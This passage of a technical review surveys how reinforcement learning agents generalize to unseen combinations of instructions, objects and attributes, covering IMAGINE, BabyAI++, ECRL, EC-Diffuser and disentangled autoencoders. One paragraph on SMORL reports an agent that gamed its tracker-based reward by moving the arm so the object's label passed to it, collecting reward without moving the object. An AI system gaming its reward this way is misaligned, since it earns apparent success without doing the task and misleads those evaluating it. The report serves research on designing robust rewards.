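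How well networks followed new instructions depended on how their convolutional filters fitted the grid. If a filter's size and step size both divide evenly into the width of a tile, and the output has exactly one cell per tile, each output cell describes one tile. León and colleagues call such a network strongly aligned. All the networks they tried learned the training instructions about equally well, but when the instruction was part of the image, only strongly aligned networks followed new ones correctly. A looser fit was enough when the instruction came through a separate channel.

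An agent that navigates well can collect rewards without understanding its instructions, so León and colleagues compared two kinds of test. The new instruction pointed to a rewarded object in one and a penalized object in the other. An agent that follows instructions should collect much more reward in the first, and the researchers looked for roughly twice as much, which is a looser standard than high accuracy. Their worlds were also made of square tiles, which filters can fit exactly, so the study does not show that better-chosen filters would have fixed negation in the 3D room.

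### One object at a time

Hill and colleagues' network received the whole view as one block. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, instead built the separation between objects into the network. Their agent, IMAGINE, moves a hand around a flat world called Playground. Each scene contains three objects drawn from 32 types: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture, water and food. Instead of an image, the agent receives a list of each object's features, which are its type, position, colour, size and whether the hand is holding it.

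A short grammar produces 256 achievable goals, such as "go top left", "grasp red cat" and "grow green animal". To grow an animal or a plant, the agent has to bring it food or water. The agent receives no instructions or external rewards. After each episode, a program acting as a caregiver describes what the agent has achieved, and the agent adopts these descriptions as goals for later episodes. The program describes only 192 of the 256 goals, and the other 64 form the test set.

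The policy turns a goal into an action in several steps. An LSTM converts the sentence g into a vector of 100 numbers. Another layer converts this vector into a gate β(g), a list of numbers between 0 and 1, with one entry for each feature of an object and of the agent's body. The policy multiplies each feature by its gate entry, which lets it keep the features that matter for the goal and suppress the others. For "grasp red cat", it could keep the features that mark cats and redness. A small network N then processes each object separately, with the same weights every time. The policy adds up the results, and a final network A converts the sum into a movement:

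π(s, g) = A( Σ_i N( s_i ⊙ β(g) ) ).

Here s_i contains the features of object i and of the agent's body, and ⊙ is entrywise multiplication. This technique is called gated attention. N has the same weights for every object, so what it learns about the first object in the list also applies to the third. Because the gate works on features, experience with red cats can help the agent with red trees.

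To detect when it has achieved a goal, the agent also trains a reward function of similar design on the caregiver's descriptions. This function scores each object separately and counts the goal as achieved if any object satisfies it.

Colas and colleagues compared this policy with a flat one that processed all three objects together. The object-by-object policy succeeded on 51% of attempts at held-out goals, and the flat one on 17%. The comparison exaggerates the difference in generalization because the flat policy also did poorly on the training goals, reaching only 40% against 95% for the object-by-object policy. Both policies used the object-by-object reward function because the flat design did even worse as a reward function.

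### Practising goals that nobody described

IMAGINE is named for its second feature, which lets the agent make up goals. If two known goals differ by a single word, the agent treats the two words as interchangeable. For example, it learns from "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" that it can swap "grasp" and "grow", so it turns "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree". This procedure generated 136 new sentences, including 56 of the 64 held-out goals. Many of the others were impossible, such as "grow red lamp", or meaningless, such as "go bottom top". The agent practised all 136, using its own reward function to judge success.

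Practice on imagined goals raised the object-by-object policy's success on the held-out goals from 51% to 76%, while the flat policy's success stayed at 15%. After this practice, the goals are no longer new to the agent, but they are still held out in the sense that no outside source ever told it whether it had achieved them.

Practising imagined goals also helped the agent with goals it had not imagined. When Colas and colleagues removed half of the imagined goals, success at growing plants improved about as much for the missing goals as for the practised ones. Using random strings of words as goals did not help, so practice on arbitrary extra goals cannot explain the improvement.

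The 64 held-out goals test five kinds of generalization. Before any practice on imagined goals, the policy's results differed sharply between them.

| What is new | Example | Goals | Policy before practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour with object | grasp red tree | 4 | excellent |
| The word itself | grasp red flower | 8 | fails |
| Verb with category | grasp any animal | 4 | excellent |
| Verb with object | grasp any fly | 4 | excellent |
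| Verb with objects that behave differently | grow any cactus | 44 | middling, at most 50% |

The word "flower" never occurs in training, so those eight goals involve a new attribute value rather than a new combination. The agent can't imagine these goals either, because it doesn't know the word. Growing plants makes up more than two thirds of the test, so it dominates the average. If the policy succeeded every time on the twelve goals rated excellent, never on flowers and half the time on plants, its average would be 34/64, or 53%, which is close to the measured 51%. The policy thus seems to have handled ordinary new combinations almost perfectly.

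Animals grow if they receive food or water, but plants grow only with water. During training, the agent learned to grow animals and to grasp plants, but nobody described a plant growing. When told to grow a plant, it brought food or water equally often, as it would for an animal. Colas and colleagues call this sensible. Greater skill at recombining words would not have helped, because the agent could not learn that plants need only water from what it was taught about "grow" and "plant" separately.

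The agent corrected the mistake only after it began to practise. Its reward function had learned to recognize growth in animals by an increase in size. This carried over to plants, so the function gave a reward when water made a plant grow and none when food had no effect. The policy gradually shifted towards water. The agent's ability to recognize that a goal had been achieved generalized better here than its ability to achieve it, so it could use its recognition of success to improve its actions. If the reward function had also been wrong about growing plants, practice would have reinforced the error.

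A companion paper, *Deep Sets for Generalization in RL* (Karch, Colas and colleagues, 2020), tested the object-by-object policy with more objects than it was trained on. Unlike the flat policy, which has a fixed number of inputs, this policy can accept any number of objects. After training with three objects, it still performed reasonably on the training goals with up to ten, but its performance on held-out goals fell quickly as objects were added. Karch and colleagues point to the sum in the formula, which grows with the number of objects and so gives the final network A values that did not occur in training. Haramati and colleagues' theorem about additional objects assumes a weighted average, which does not grow in this way.

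The original design also processes each object separately, so it cannot represent a goal such as "grasp the thing to the right of the dog". Karch and colleagues modified the reward function to compare pairs of objects, which takes six comparisons for four objects. The modified function detected success on held-out two-object goals with an F1 score of 0.97 out of 1. The F1 score combines the share of true cases that a system finds with the share of its detections that are correct. Karch and colleagues did not train a policy to pursue these goals.

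### Tying words to the right part of the scene

Text can describe the world as well as the goal. *Zero-Shot Compositional Policy Learning via Language Grounding* (Cao, Wang et al.) introduced BabyAI++, a grid world whose coloured floor tiles have special effects. For example, a tile may be a trap that ends the episode, or it may swap the agent's left and right turns. The effects of the colours change between episodes, and a text such as "green tiles are trap" describes the current effects to the agent. In an object pick-up task, training covered four of the six pairings of two colours with three effects, leaving out green traps and slippery blue tiles.

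The agents differed in how they combined text and image. FiLM, a widely used method, uses the text to compute a multiplier and an offset for each image feature and applies them to the whole image. Cao and colleagues' own method used attention to match each square of the grid to the sentence that described it, then attached that sentence's code to the square.

In training, FiLM scored 94.4% and the attention method 94.9%. When the test allowed all six pairings, FiLM dropped to 70.1% and the attention method only to 91.9%. An agent that ignored the text scored 86.3%, so the way FiLM used the text did more harm than good on new pairings. Because the test mixed new pairings with familiar ones, these averages probably understate the harm from the new ones. In one recorded run in a larger environment, the FiLM agent walked onto a green trap that the attention agent avoided. But in a task of placing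 one object next to another, where the agent received both the instruction and the description, FiLM scored 90.5% in training and 91.1% in the test.

In *Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning via Induced Model Sparsity*, Spilsbury and Ilin (2022) separated the agent's choice of object from its ability to reach it. Their agent followed instructions such as "go to the red ball" on an 8 × 8 grid. The objects came in three types and six colours, and they held out one type for each colour, including red balls and blue keys. A goal identification module marked the requested object's square, and a separate planner then worked out a route.

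The module compares each word with each attribute of a square separately. For square j its score is

S_j = Π_q σ( α Σ_w c_jq · g_w + β ),

where c_jq is the code for attribute q of the square (its colour, for instance), g_w is the code for word w, and their product measures how well they match. The function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and α and β are two learned numbers. Multiplying over the attributes works like a logical "and": a blue ball matches "ball" but not "red", so its score is close to zero. Training also penalizes every link between a word and an attribute, so that only the useful links survive. Without this penalty, the module sometimes linked the word "box" with the colour blue.

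Spilsbury and Ilin measured how accurately different networks located the goal, again with F1 scores.

| Goal identification by | Trained combinations | Held-out combinations |
|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 0.983 | 0.015 |
| Transformer | 1.000 | 0.799 |
| Attention with the penalty only | 0.974 | 0.069 |
| Attention with separate attributes only | 0.891 | 0.739 |
| Attention with both | 0.951 | 0.951 |

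FiLM located trained goals almost perfectly but almost never located held-out ones. The task involved no movement, so these failures were all in selecting the target. Separating the attributes produced most of the improvement, and the penalty added the rest. The penalty alone did almost nothing, because a network that codes "red ball" as a single unit has no separate link for "red" that the penalty could preserve.

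The complete agent also needed only 50 demonstrations per goal to match the peak performance that the standard networks typically reached with 2,500. But it cannot handle goals made of several parts, such as "go to the red ball and then the blue key", and it needs to see the whole grid. The simulator also supplied colour and type as separate numbers, so the network did not have to tell them apart in an image.

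### Single words before pairs

Another way to separate attributes is to change the order of training. In *Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Reinforcement*, Lin, Azaman and colleagues (2023) placed an agent in a 3D room with four objects, drawn from five colours and five shapes. The design resembled that of Hill and colleagues' plain agent. Training used 20 of the 25 colour-shape pairs, and the other five, including red capsules and black spheres, appeared only in the test. Lin and colleagues counted how many episodes the agent needed to reach an average reward of 9 out of 10.

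Agents that trained on two-word instructions from the start needed about 67,400 episodes for the training pairs and 94,800 for the held-out pairs. Other agents first learned single words: they had to go to any blue object when told only "blue", and to any cube when told only "cube". When these agents moved on to two-word instructions, they needed 600 episodes for the training pairs and 5,500 for the held-out pairs.

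The twentyfold speed-up on held-out pairs does not count the first stage, which took 168,000 episodes. In total, learning single words first took nearly twice as long as training only on pairs. It helped in a harder test, in which the agent heard three words, such as "red sphere cylinder", and had to find the matching pair of objects. None of the agents had trained on such instructions. On three-word combinations that shared no pairs with training, the agents that had started with single words earned an average reward of 5.6. Agents that had trained only on pairs averaged −5.1, and their average fell to −23.2 when Lin and colleagues extended their training to match the other group's total.

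More training on pairs therefore made the agents worse at going beyond pairs. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory, kernel models generalize better when their representation encodes single components strongly relative to whole combinations. This may explain the result, because an agent can only obey the instruction "blue" if it separates color from shape. Lin and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they trained only three agents per condition.

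They also compared ways of encoding the words. With CLIP, a text encoder pretrained on pictures and captions, agents trained on pairs mastered the held-out pairs after 72,600 episodes. With BERT, which was pretrained on text alone, they had not mastered them after 200,000. After 50,000 episodes, the codes from CLIP were clearly arranged by colour and shape, while BERT's codes for different instructions overlapped heavily. This was an early sign that pretraining can supply some of the structure that other researchers built in by hand, but it also means that the test combinations are no longer guaranteed to be new.

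### Rich experience or built-in structure

Hill and colleagues argue that a plain network can generalize well if its experience is rich enough, and that simplified training environments explain many of the failures in earlier studies. Other researchers think a network needs parts designed for recombination. The results from the 3D room support Hill and colleagues' view, because changing the camera or adding more words improved generalization without any change to the network.

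The clearest evidence for built-in structure comes from an experiment that did the reverse and changed the network while the tasks stayed the same. Logeswaran, Carvalho and Lee (2023), in *Learning Compositional Tasks from Language Instructions*, trained agents in a simulated kitchen on instructions from crowd workers, such as "pick up the knife and use it to chop the bread". At each step the agent estimated the value of every possible interaction b (pick up, place, slice and so on) with every object o in reach. One version gave each pair of interaction and object its own value. Another split the value into a sum,

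Q(b, o) = f(b) + h(o),

where both terms also depend on the part of the instruction that the agent is currently carrying out, and f depends on the scene as well.

On familiar tasks, the version with separate values succeeded 93% of the time and the version with a sum 95%. On tasks with a new pairing of objects, such as placing a potato on a plate, the success rates were 44% and 94%. On new pairings of task and object, they were 34% and 91%. For example, an agent that had learned to pick up lettuce and to slice apples had to slice lettuce. Slicing lettuce never earned a reward in training, so the version with separate values had not learned to value it. The version with a sum could add the value of "slice", learned from slicing apples, to the value of "lettuce", learned from picking it up.

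This is the additive rule from the mathematics, and it brings the same restriction. For any two interactions and two objects,

Q(slice, bread) + Q(pick up, knife) = Q(slice, knife) + Q(pick up, bread).

The agent therefore cannot rate both sensible actions above both senseless ones at once. Logeswaran and colleagues' agent largely avoids this problem by attending to one step of the instruction at a time, so normally only one action is right. A task with several good actions available at once would be harder for it.

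The two views conflict less than they appear to, because Hill and colleagues never varied the network's structure, and none of the studies of structure varied how rich the agent's surroundings were. Some agents also generalized without specialized structure. Spilsbury and Ilin's Transformer had no built-in separation of attributes and still found most of the held-out goals, although it needed many more demonstrations than their own design. Lin and colleagues' plain agent mastered its held-out pairs, but about 27,000 episodes later than its training pairs. It seems that structure mainly reduces how much experience an agent needs, and that varied experience can make up for much of the missing structure.

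All of these experiments trained agents on most of the possible pairings. Hill and colleagues used 96 of 100 colour-shape pairings, Lin and colleagues 20 of 25, and Spilsbury and Ilin 12 of 18. If each attribute contributes independently, 19, 9 and 8 well-chosen pairings would have been enough. So the training data were sufficient, and FiLM failed on red balls because it had not learned a rule that the data supported. The four matching cells of the cube-and-plate table are a harder case because they fit more than one rule. None of these studies tested such sparse coverage, so their high scores are not evidence that agents would succeed with it.

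The successes of built-in structure also depended on inputs that were already divided into objects or features. Colas and colleagues listed the features of every object, Spilsbury and Ilin received colour and type as separate numbers, and Logeswaran and colleagues relied on a perfect object recognizer. Hill and colleagues and Lin and colleagues gave their agents raw images instead. In the real world, an agent that processes its goal object by object first has to find the objects in the pixels, and its mistakes there will carry over into how it reads the goal.

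## Object-by-object representations of image goals

An agent whose goal is an image has to work out from the pixels which objects the image shows and where they belong. The simplest method is to compress the goal image into one list of numbers, do the same to the current camera image, and reward the agent for bringing the two lists closer together. This works for one object, but with several, a single number may combine information about more than one of them. Suppose one number is the average position of two cubes. If the cubes are at 2 and 8 but should swap places, the number is 5 for both images, even though both cubes are in the wrong place.

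An object-centric representation describes the scene as a set of vectors, ideally one or a few for each object. The agent extracts one set from the current image and another from the goal image, matches the vectors across the two sets, and moves each object towards its place in the goal. Between 2020 and 2026, a series of closely related systems used this idea to train simulated robot arms to rearrange objects on a table.

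### One object at a time

*Self-supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-centric Representations* (Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius, 2020) gives two reasons why a single vector is a poor representation of many objects. First, the codes of different objects can overlap in the vector, which researchers call the binding problem. Second, a reward based on the whole vector pushes the agent to move all the objects to their goals at once, which is much harder to learn than moving one.

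Their system, SMORL, avoids both problems by treating each object as a separate goal. A visual model called SCALOR, trained on images without labels, finds the objects and gives each one a "what" code for its appearance and a "where" code for its position and size. In training, the agent picks an object it can see, samples a new position for it, and practises moving it there. The reward is

r = −‖where_k − where_g‖,

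where g is the goal and k is the object in the current image whose "what" code is closest to the goal's. If no object looks similar enough, the agent receives a fixed penalty. The policy uses attention in much the same way: the goal determines how much weight each object in the scene gets. At test time, SCALOR splits the goal image into single-object goals and the agent works through them in turn.

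Zadaianchuk and colleagues first tested the benefit of this division without images, by giving SMORL and a standard reinforcement learning agent the true coordinates of every object. The standard agent, which received them as one long vector, did about as well as SMORL with two objects. With three or four, it failed to rearrange any, even though the researchers had used more than 500 training runs to tune it. So combining all the objects into a single vector can hurt performance even when every coordinate is correct.

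When working from images, SMORL clearly beat two earlier single-vector methods, RIG and Skew-Fit, at moving two objects from random starting positions to random targets. It did only about as well as the better of them when the objects always started in the same places. It also did much worse than the standard agent with true coordinates, probably because SCALOR handled hidden objects poorly and sometimes missed visible ones.

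An early version of the reward used SCALOR to track each object from frame to frame, and the agent learned to exploit the tracking. It held the robot's arm directly above an object until the tracker transferred the object's label to the arm, then moved the arm to the goal and collected the reward without moving the object. Matching objects by appearance prevented this exploit.

SMORL also ignores the effect of moving one object on the others. A puck that is already in place may get knocked away while the arm moves the next one. Zadaianchuk, Martius and Yang (2021), in *Self-supervised Reinforcement Learning with Independently Controllable Subgoals*, addressed this with SRICS. It first learns from random movements which objects affect which others, and draws these links as a graph. The graph shows which objects the agent needs in order to move object i, and all the others should stay still.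 The reward adds a term for this to the usual distance:

r = −‖s_i − goal_i‖ + α (sel_i − 1).

While object i is moving toward its goal, the selectivity sel_i is the distance i moved in the last step, divided by the total distance moved by i and all the objects that should stay still. If the arm pushes the target puck 4 cm and bumps another by 1 cm, selectivity is 4/5. α sets how heavily bumping is penalized. SRICS also uses the graph to order the goals, so that the arm moves to its own final position only after it has placed the pucks.

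SRICS came closer to the goal arrangements than SMORL, especially when a spring connected two of the pucks. Removing either the selectivity term or the ordering made it perform worse. However, SRICS did not have to find objects in images, because it took their positions and identities directly from the simulator, as did several of the agents that followed goals given in words.

SRICS is the only system in this series whose designers deliberately held out a combination. Zadaianchuk and colleagues trained the agent on three of the four possible three-object sets that can be drawn from four objects. They tested it on the fourth set, where it did about as well as in the ordinary three-object task. This is a mild test because an agent trained on the sets ABC, ABD and ACD has already seen every pair in the held-out set BCD. The agent also moves one object at a time, so the other objects present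 matter only when objects collide.

### Comparing two sets of particles

Some goals require the agent to consider several objects together. For instance, if two cubes must go into a narrow corridor, the one that belongs at the back has to go in first. Haramati and colleagues designed their 2024 system, entity-centric reinforcement learning (ECRL), for such cases.

A pretrained model called Deep Latent Particles turns each camera image into 24 particles. Each particle has ten numbers: two for its position, two for its size, one for depth, one for transparency and four for the appearance of the region around it. That makes 240 numbers per image. The single-vector baseline used 256 numbers per image, so a smaller representation does not explain its failure.

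Nothing in the particles shows which one in the current image corresponds to which one in the goal, or which ones from the front camera match those from the side camera. The policy, called the Entity Interaction Transformer, learns this in four steps:

1. The current particles exchange information through attention, so the code for a red cube can reflect that a green cube is in its way.
2. Each current particle attends to the goal particles. The red cube's particle can put most of its weight on the red cube in the goal image and pick up the target position.
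3. The current particles exchange information again, now with their targets included.
4. A last attention step combines them into one vector, from which a small network computes the movement of the arm.

The order of the particles makes no difference to the result, and the number of particles can vary.

Haramati and colleagues also built a reward from the particles. It matches particles between the two images by appearance and then measures how far apart the matched particles are:

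D is the average distance from current particles to their matches in the goal, plus the average distance from goal particles to their matches in the current image.

The reward is −D. Particles matched to the same particle count as one, and a filter removes the robot's particles. If the red cube is 10 cm from its target and the green cube is already in place, D is (10 + 0)/2 + (10 + 0)/2 = 10 cm. An agent could lower D by hiding a cube or pushing it off the table, so particles without a match incur a penalty.

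Training with this reward was much less effective than training with a reward computed from the simulator's true positions. With three cubes, the agent placed all of them in 58.0% of trials, compared with 91.9% using the true reward. The main experiments use the true reward, which let Haramati and colleagues focus on representation.

All methods learned to push one cube, but with two or more, the single-vector baseline did not learn from images at all. This failure may not be due to the representation alone, because the baseline also used an ordinary policy network without attention. The result also does not test generalization to unfamiliar pairs of cubes, because the baseline never learned to push two cubes in the first place.

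The hardest comparison with SMORL used goals in which three cubes had to end up touching. The agents had trained on goals with random positions, where such tight arrangements are uncommon. ECRL succeeded in 96.3% of trials with true positions and 71.0% with images, so it did about as well from images as SMORL did with true positions (71.6%). ECRL's success rate from images was still about 21 points lower than on random goals.

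The choice of object-centric model was critical. Haramati and colleagues replaced the particle model with Slot Attention, which Wiedemer and colleagues had tested on unseen combinations. The agent handled one cube without difficulty, but its success rate with two was about 0%. Slot Attention often put both cubes into one slot, and the agent learned to push them both to the midpoint between their two goals. As in the ruler example, the agent could infer only one location for the two cubes, and the midpoint was a sensible target given that location. The particle model largely avoids this problem because it uses many particles, each with too little capacity to describe two cubes.

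### Demonstrations and subgoals

In *EC-Diffuser*, Qi, Haramati and colleagues (2024) trained a policy on the same particles by imitation. For each pushing task, they recorded 2,000 demonstrations by an ECRL agent with access to true positions. Imitation raises a new difficulty, because one demonstration may move the red cube first and another the blue cube. A policy that outputs a single best guess can produce a compromise that moves neither cube properly.

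EC-Diffuser uses diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible example remains. The policy generates a short sequence of future particles and the actions that lead to them, performs the first action, and then generates a new sequence. Different noise can lead to different orders of moving the cubes, so the policy does not have to average those orders.

With three cubes, EC-Diffuser succeeded in 89.4% of trials, while the Entity Interaction Transformer, trained to imitate the same demonstrations from the same particles, succeeded in 14.1%. An object-centric representation is therefore not enough on its own. EC-Diffuser's success rate with three cubes fell to 52.9% when it did not generate future particles.

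Qi and colleagues also compared representations while keeping the policy and training procedure fixed, which isolated the effect of the representation in a way that ECRL's baseline did not.

| Input to the same policy | 1 cube | 2 cubes | 3 cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vector | 82.9% | 8.9% | 0.8% |
| Slot Attention | 93.4% | 36.4% | 25.5% |
| Particles | 94.8% | 91.7% | 89.4% |
| True positions | 98.5% | 96.3% | 91.6% |

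This is the best evidence in the series that separating the objects matters in itself. But the ranking did not hold in a simulated kitchen, where the policy learned from 566 human demonstrations and had to complete four tasks, such as opening a cabinet and moving a kettle. Policies using Slot Attention completed 3.34 tasks on average, compared with 3.03 for those using particles. Qi and colleagues examined the slots and found it hard to conclude that capturing the kitchen's objects explained the advantage.

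Long tasks pose a different problem. An agent that receives a reward only when every object is in place has to learn the value of early moves from a distant success, and small errors in its estimates build up over the steps in between. Haramati, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion*, added a second level that proposes intermediate goals. A diffusion model generates up to 256 candidate subgoals, each a set of particles that describes a scene up to 50 steps ahead. The agent's value function V then selects one:

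- It keeps the candidates that the agent can probably reach from the current state s, those with V(s, subgoal) above a threshold.
- Among these, it picks the one closest to the final goal, with the highest V(subgoal, goal).

The agent receives −1 for every step before it reaches a goal, so V roughly measures how many steps remain. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold of −30 used for cubes corresponds to about 35 steps. The system chooses a new subgoal after 25 or 50 steps, depending on the task. Once the agent is closer to the final goal than the best subgoal is, it heads straight for the final goal.

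The subgoals tended to change one object at a time, although nothing in the training required this. In scenes with three cubes, they moved 1.36 cubes on average, compared with 2.96 for a model that predicted a single weighted average of possible futures. The diffusion model apparently copies most objects from the current scene and a few from the goal. Occasionally it copies the same cube from both, so the subgoal shows that cube in two places.

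The main task was to pick up, place and push three cubes. Without subgoals, the same learning algorithm succeeded in 34.3% of trials with true positions in a single vector and 51.5% with a separate vector for each object. Separate vectors also helped when the agent worked from images, raising its success rate from 0% to 25.0%. Adding subgoals raised the success rate of the agent with separate vectors to 82.5% with true positions and 64.3% from images.

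### More cubes than in training

Three of these systems trained on scenes with three cubes and were tested on scenes with up to six. Cube colours came from the same six options in training and testing. The table gives the share of image-based trials in which every cube reached its goal.

| Cubes in the scene | ECRL | EC-Diffuser | Hierarchical version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (training) | 83.8% | 83.3% | 64.3% |
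| 4 | 72.3% | 62.5% | 38.3% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 44.8% | 19.3% |
| 6 | 39.8% | 24.0% | 9.5% |

The first two systems only pushed cubes and the third also had to lift them, so its lower scores partly reflect a harder task.

The success rate falls more steeply than the agent's skill with individual cubes, because a trial fails if even one cube is misplaced. ECRL brought 94.2% of individual cubes to their goals in scenes with three cubes and 82.6% in scenes with six. If each of six cubes had an independent 82.6% chance, all six would succeed in about 32% of trials, not far from the measured 39.8%. The average reward per step fell from −0.175 with three cubes to −0.294 with six, dropping by roughly the same amount with each added cube. That fits the linear growth in error that Haramati and colleagues' theorem predicts, although the theorem covers at most five objects after training on three.

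Haramati and colleagues tested agents in scenes with four cubes and measured how far the worst-placed cube ended up from its goal. The distance was 0.051 for an agent trained on three cubes, 0.149 for one trained on two, and 0.311 for one trained on a single cube. The researchers suggest that three cubes get in each other's way often enough for the agent to learn to deal with obstruction.

In a separate demonstration, an agent trained on one red, one green and one blue cube faced a table with twelve cubes, four of each colour. Its goal image showed three cubes of different colours, and it gathered the cubes on the table around the goal position of the matching colour. Haramati and colleagues show this as a recorded run and give no success rate.

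The results also depend on the visual model's training data. The particle models for both ECRL and EC-Diffuser were trained on images with six cubes. In tests with up to six cubes, only the policy had to handle more objects than in training. The particle model also had to do so only in the sorting task. The hierarchical version is a stricter test because its particle model was trained on the same three-object data as the agent, though the researchers increased the number of particles for larger scenes. Its success rate with six cubes was about 15% of its three-cube rate when it used images and about 31% when it used true positions, so perception probably accounts for part of the loss.

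### Unfamiliar colours and shapes

Haramati and colleagues also changed the cubes. They measured how often a 2024 agent trained on red, green and blue cubes placed all three modified objects correctly.

| Change | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 91.9% |
| Star-shaped objects | 90.2% |
| Ten times heavier | 88.1% |
| Twenty times heavier | 75.1% |
| 1.5 times longer in one direction | 74.3% |
| Twice as long in one direction | 40.3% |
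| Twice as long in both directions | 2.6% |
| Colours new to the policy | 37.9% |
| Colours new to the policy and the particle model | 55.0% |

The colour results involve new attribute values rather than new combinations, but they show how an encoder can cause an agent to pursue the wrong goal. The particle model replaced unfamiliar colours with the nearest familiar ones, so brown became green, orange became yellow, and pink became purple. A policy that handles green cubes correctly can also handle brown ones, as long as the encoder consistently represents brown as green.

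Haramati and colleagues describe two ways this can fail. Because of shading, the encoder may assign a cube one colour in the current image and another in the goal. It may also assign two cubes the same colour, so that the agent cannot tell which belongs where. This would explain why colours new to both the encoder and the policy gave better results than colours new only to the policy. Success depended less on whether the encoder had been trained on each colour than on whether it could distinguish the colours in a scene.

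With three cubes, EC-Diffuser's success rate was 90.9% on new colours and 89.5% on familiar ones. If success depends on which colours appear together, a different selection of colours could explain why ECRL's results differed. EC-Diffuser's success rate was only 13.9% on T-shaped blocks. The particle model reconstructed each T recognizably as a cluster of cubes, but the policy had learned how separate cubes move, and a T moves as one piece.

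### What the tests cover

All of these papers except the first SMORL study and the SRICS study call their tests "compositional generalization". *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) also cites ECRL as work that probes it. The series mostly tests generalization to a new number of objects, which is one of the four kinds of novelty covered by the term.

| System | What changed at test | Kind of novelty | How the researchers reported failures |
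|---|---|---|---|
| SMORL | Two objects to one | Number of objects | Average distance from goals |
| SRICS | A new set of three objects | None of the four | Average distance from goals |
| ECRL | Three cubes to between one and six, or twelve for sorting; new colours, shapes and masses | Number of objects; new attribute values | Success rates and distances, with causes described but not counted |
| EC-Diffuser | Three cubes to between one and six; three T-blocks to four; new colours and shapes | Number of objects; new attribute values | Success rates, distances and angles |
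| Hierarchical version | Three objects to fewer or more | Number of objects | Success rates |

SRICS falls outside the four kinds because only the set of objects in its test scene is new. The individual objects and their positions are familiar, and the number of objects is the usual one. Ejaz and Bareinboim distinguish combining features from combining objects, and consider performance on unseen combinations of objects relatively understudied.

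None of the five systems was tested on a colour and shape that had never appeared together in training, or on moving an object to a part of the table where it had never gone. The researchers sampled positions at random, and in the experiments with six colours they sampled the colours at random too. Six colours give 20 possible sets of three, and if we divide the table into ten regions, three cubes have 1,000 possible goal arrangements. That makes roughly 20,000 goals, of which 2,000 demonstrations can cover at most a tenth. Most test goals are therefore new as a whole, and an agent that succeeds on them has recombined what it learned. But each colour appears in about 1,000 of the demonstrations, or about 100 times in each region, so every pairing of a colour with a region is familiar, and training has no systematic gap that would leave a wrong rule uncorrected.

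In their 2026 paper, Haramati and colleagues directly address new pairings of position and colour. They say sample efficiency measures this kind of generalization, and observe that object-centric agents reach their best performance after far fewer training updates than single-vector agents. Faster learning is consistent with reusing knowledge across colours and positions, but it could also come from an easier reward signal or better perception. It also doesn't show how the agent would handle a pairing left out of training.

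One task in that paper, Push-Tetris, has the same ambiguity as the cube-and-plate table. The agent pushes blocks of seven shapes, and each shape always has its own colour, so an agent that matches blocks to goals by colour alone would do as well as one that matches them by shape. A yellow block in a shape that had always been red would distinguish the two rules, but the tests changed only the number of blocks.

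There is reason to expect good results on a held-out pairing of colour and position, because the particles store position and appearance in separate numbers, and ECRL's image-based reward uses appearance only for matching and position only for distance. But the policy receives both and could learn rules that depend on the two together, such as pushing red cubes only towards the left. Spilsbury and Ilin's agent needed both separate attributes and a penalty on superfluous links to do equally well on trained and held-out goals.

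It is easy to set up a test that deliberately leaves some attribute combinations out of training. *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (2025), which studies agents that learn from object-centric predictions of the future, includes a task with nine combinations of shape and colour, seven for training and two for evaluation. A similar test for position could be made by never sending the red cube to the left half of the table in training.

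An agent that puts a red and a green cube at each other's goals scores two misses, the same as an agent that never touches them, and the cubes may end up about as far from their own goals in both cases. Researchers could tell these failures apart without new training by counting how often a cube ends up at another cube's goal, since the simulator already tracks where every cube is.

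## Disentangled and discrete goal codes

The particle-based goals of the cube-pushing agents represent each object separately. A disentangled representation also separates the attributes of a single object, so that one coordinate encodes its colour, another its shape and another its position. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) explains why this should help with unseen combinations. If colour and shape each have their own coordinate, a red pear has a familiar value on both, even if the training data contained only red apples and green pears.

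Most disentangled codes come from variational autoencoders, which encode an image as a short list of numbers and add noise to them before decoding. Variants such as β-VAE push the numbers to vary more independently, which often gives each attribute its own number without the need for attribute labels. *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016) proposed that a model that captures this structure should be able to recombine attribute values it has learned.

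*Spatial Broadcast Decoder* (2019) describes an early test of an autoencoder trained on pictures of a single circle that never appeared in the middle of the image. The autoencoder still gave circles in the middle almost exactly the codes expected from their positions.

### Squares that turn into ellipses

In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) made the test harder. One of their two datasets, dSprites, contains white shapes on a black background that vary in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. They divided each attribute's range into three, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and left one out of training (small ellipses in the bottom right corner at certain angles). In a separate test, they left out all squares in the right half of the image but kept squares on the left and other shapes on the right.

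All the models reconstructed the small ellipses and none reconstructed the squares on the right, however disentangled their codes were. Models with entangled codes tended to draw a blob in the right place, while those with more disentangled codes drew the most similar shape they had seen there, such as an ellipse, which is the visual counterpart of substitution. The results were similar on 3DShapes, a dataset of coloured objects in a room, when training left out one shape in half of the colours.

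Montero and colleagues then removed the encoder and gave the decoder the true attribute values. It still failed to draw the missing combination, so a perfect code was not enough. They also trained a model to change one attribute of an image to match another image, a task that requires recombination, but this did not help. The model's error (a negative log-likelihood, where lower is better) was 50 in training and 346 on the missing squares. When only one of the 243 combinations was missing, its error was 37 in training and 14 in testing.

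Too little coverage does not obviously explain these failures. Training covered five of the six combinations of three shapes and two image halves, and an additive rule would need only four. But an image is not additive in shape and position, because whether a given pixel is white depends on both at once.

In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation by choosing attributes that affect different pixels. They left some combinations of floor and wall colour in 3DShapes out of training, and the models reconstructed them correctly. The models failed on left-out combinations of an object's shape with its colour or position. A network can learn floor and wall colour from separate parts of the image, but it has to work out how shape and position jointly produce the same pixels.

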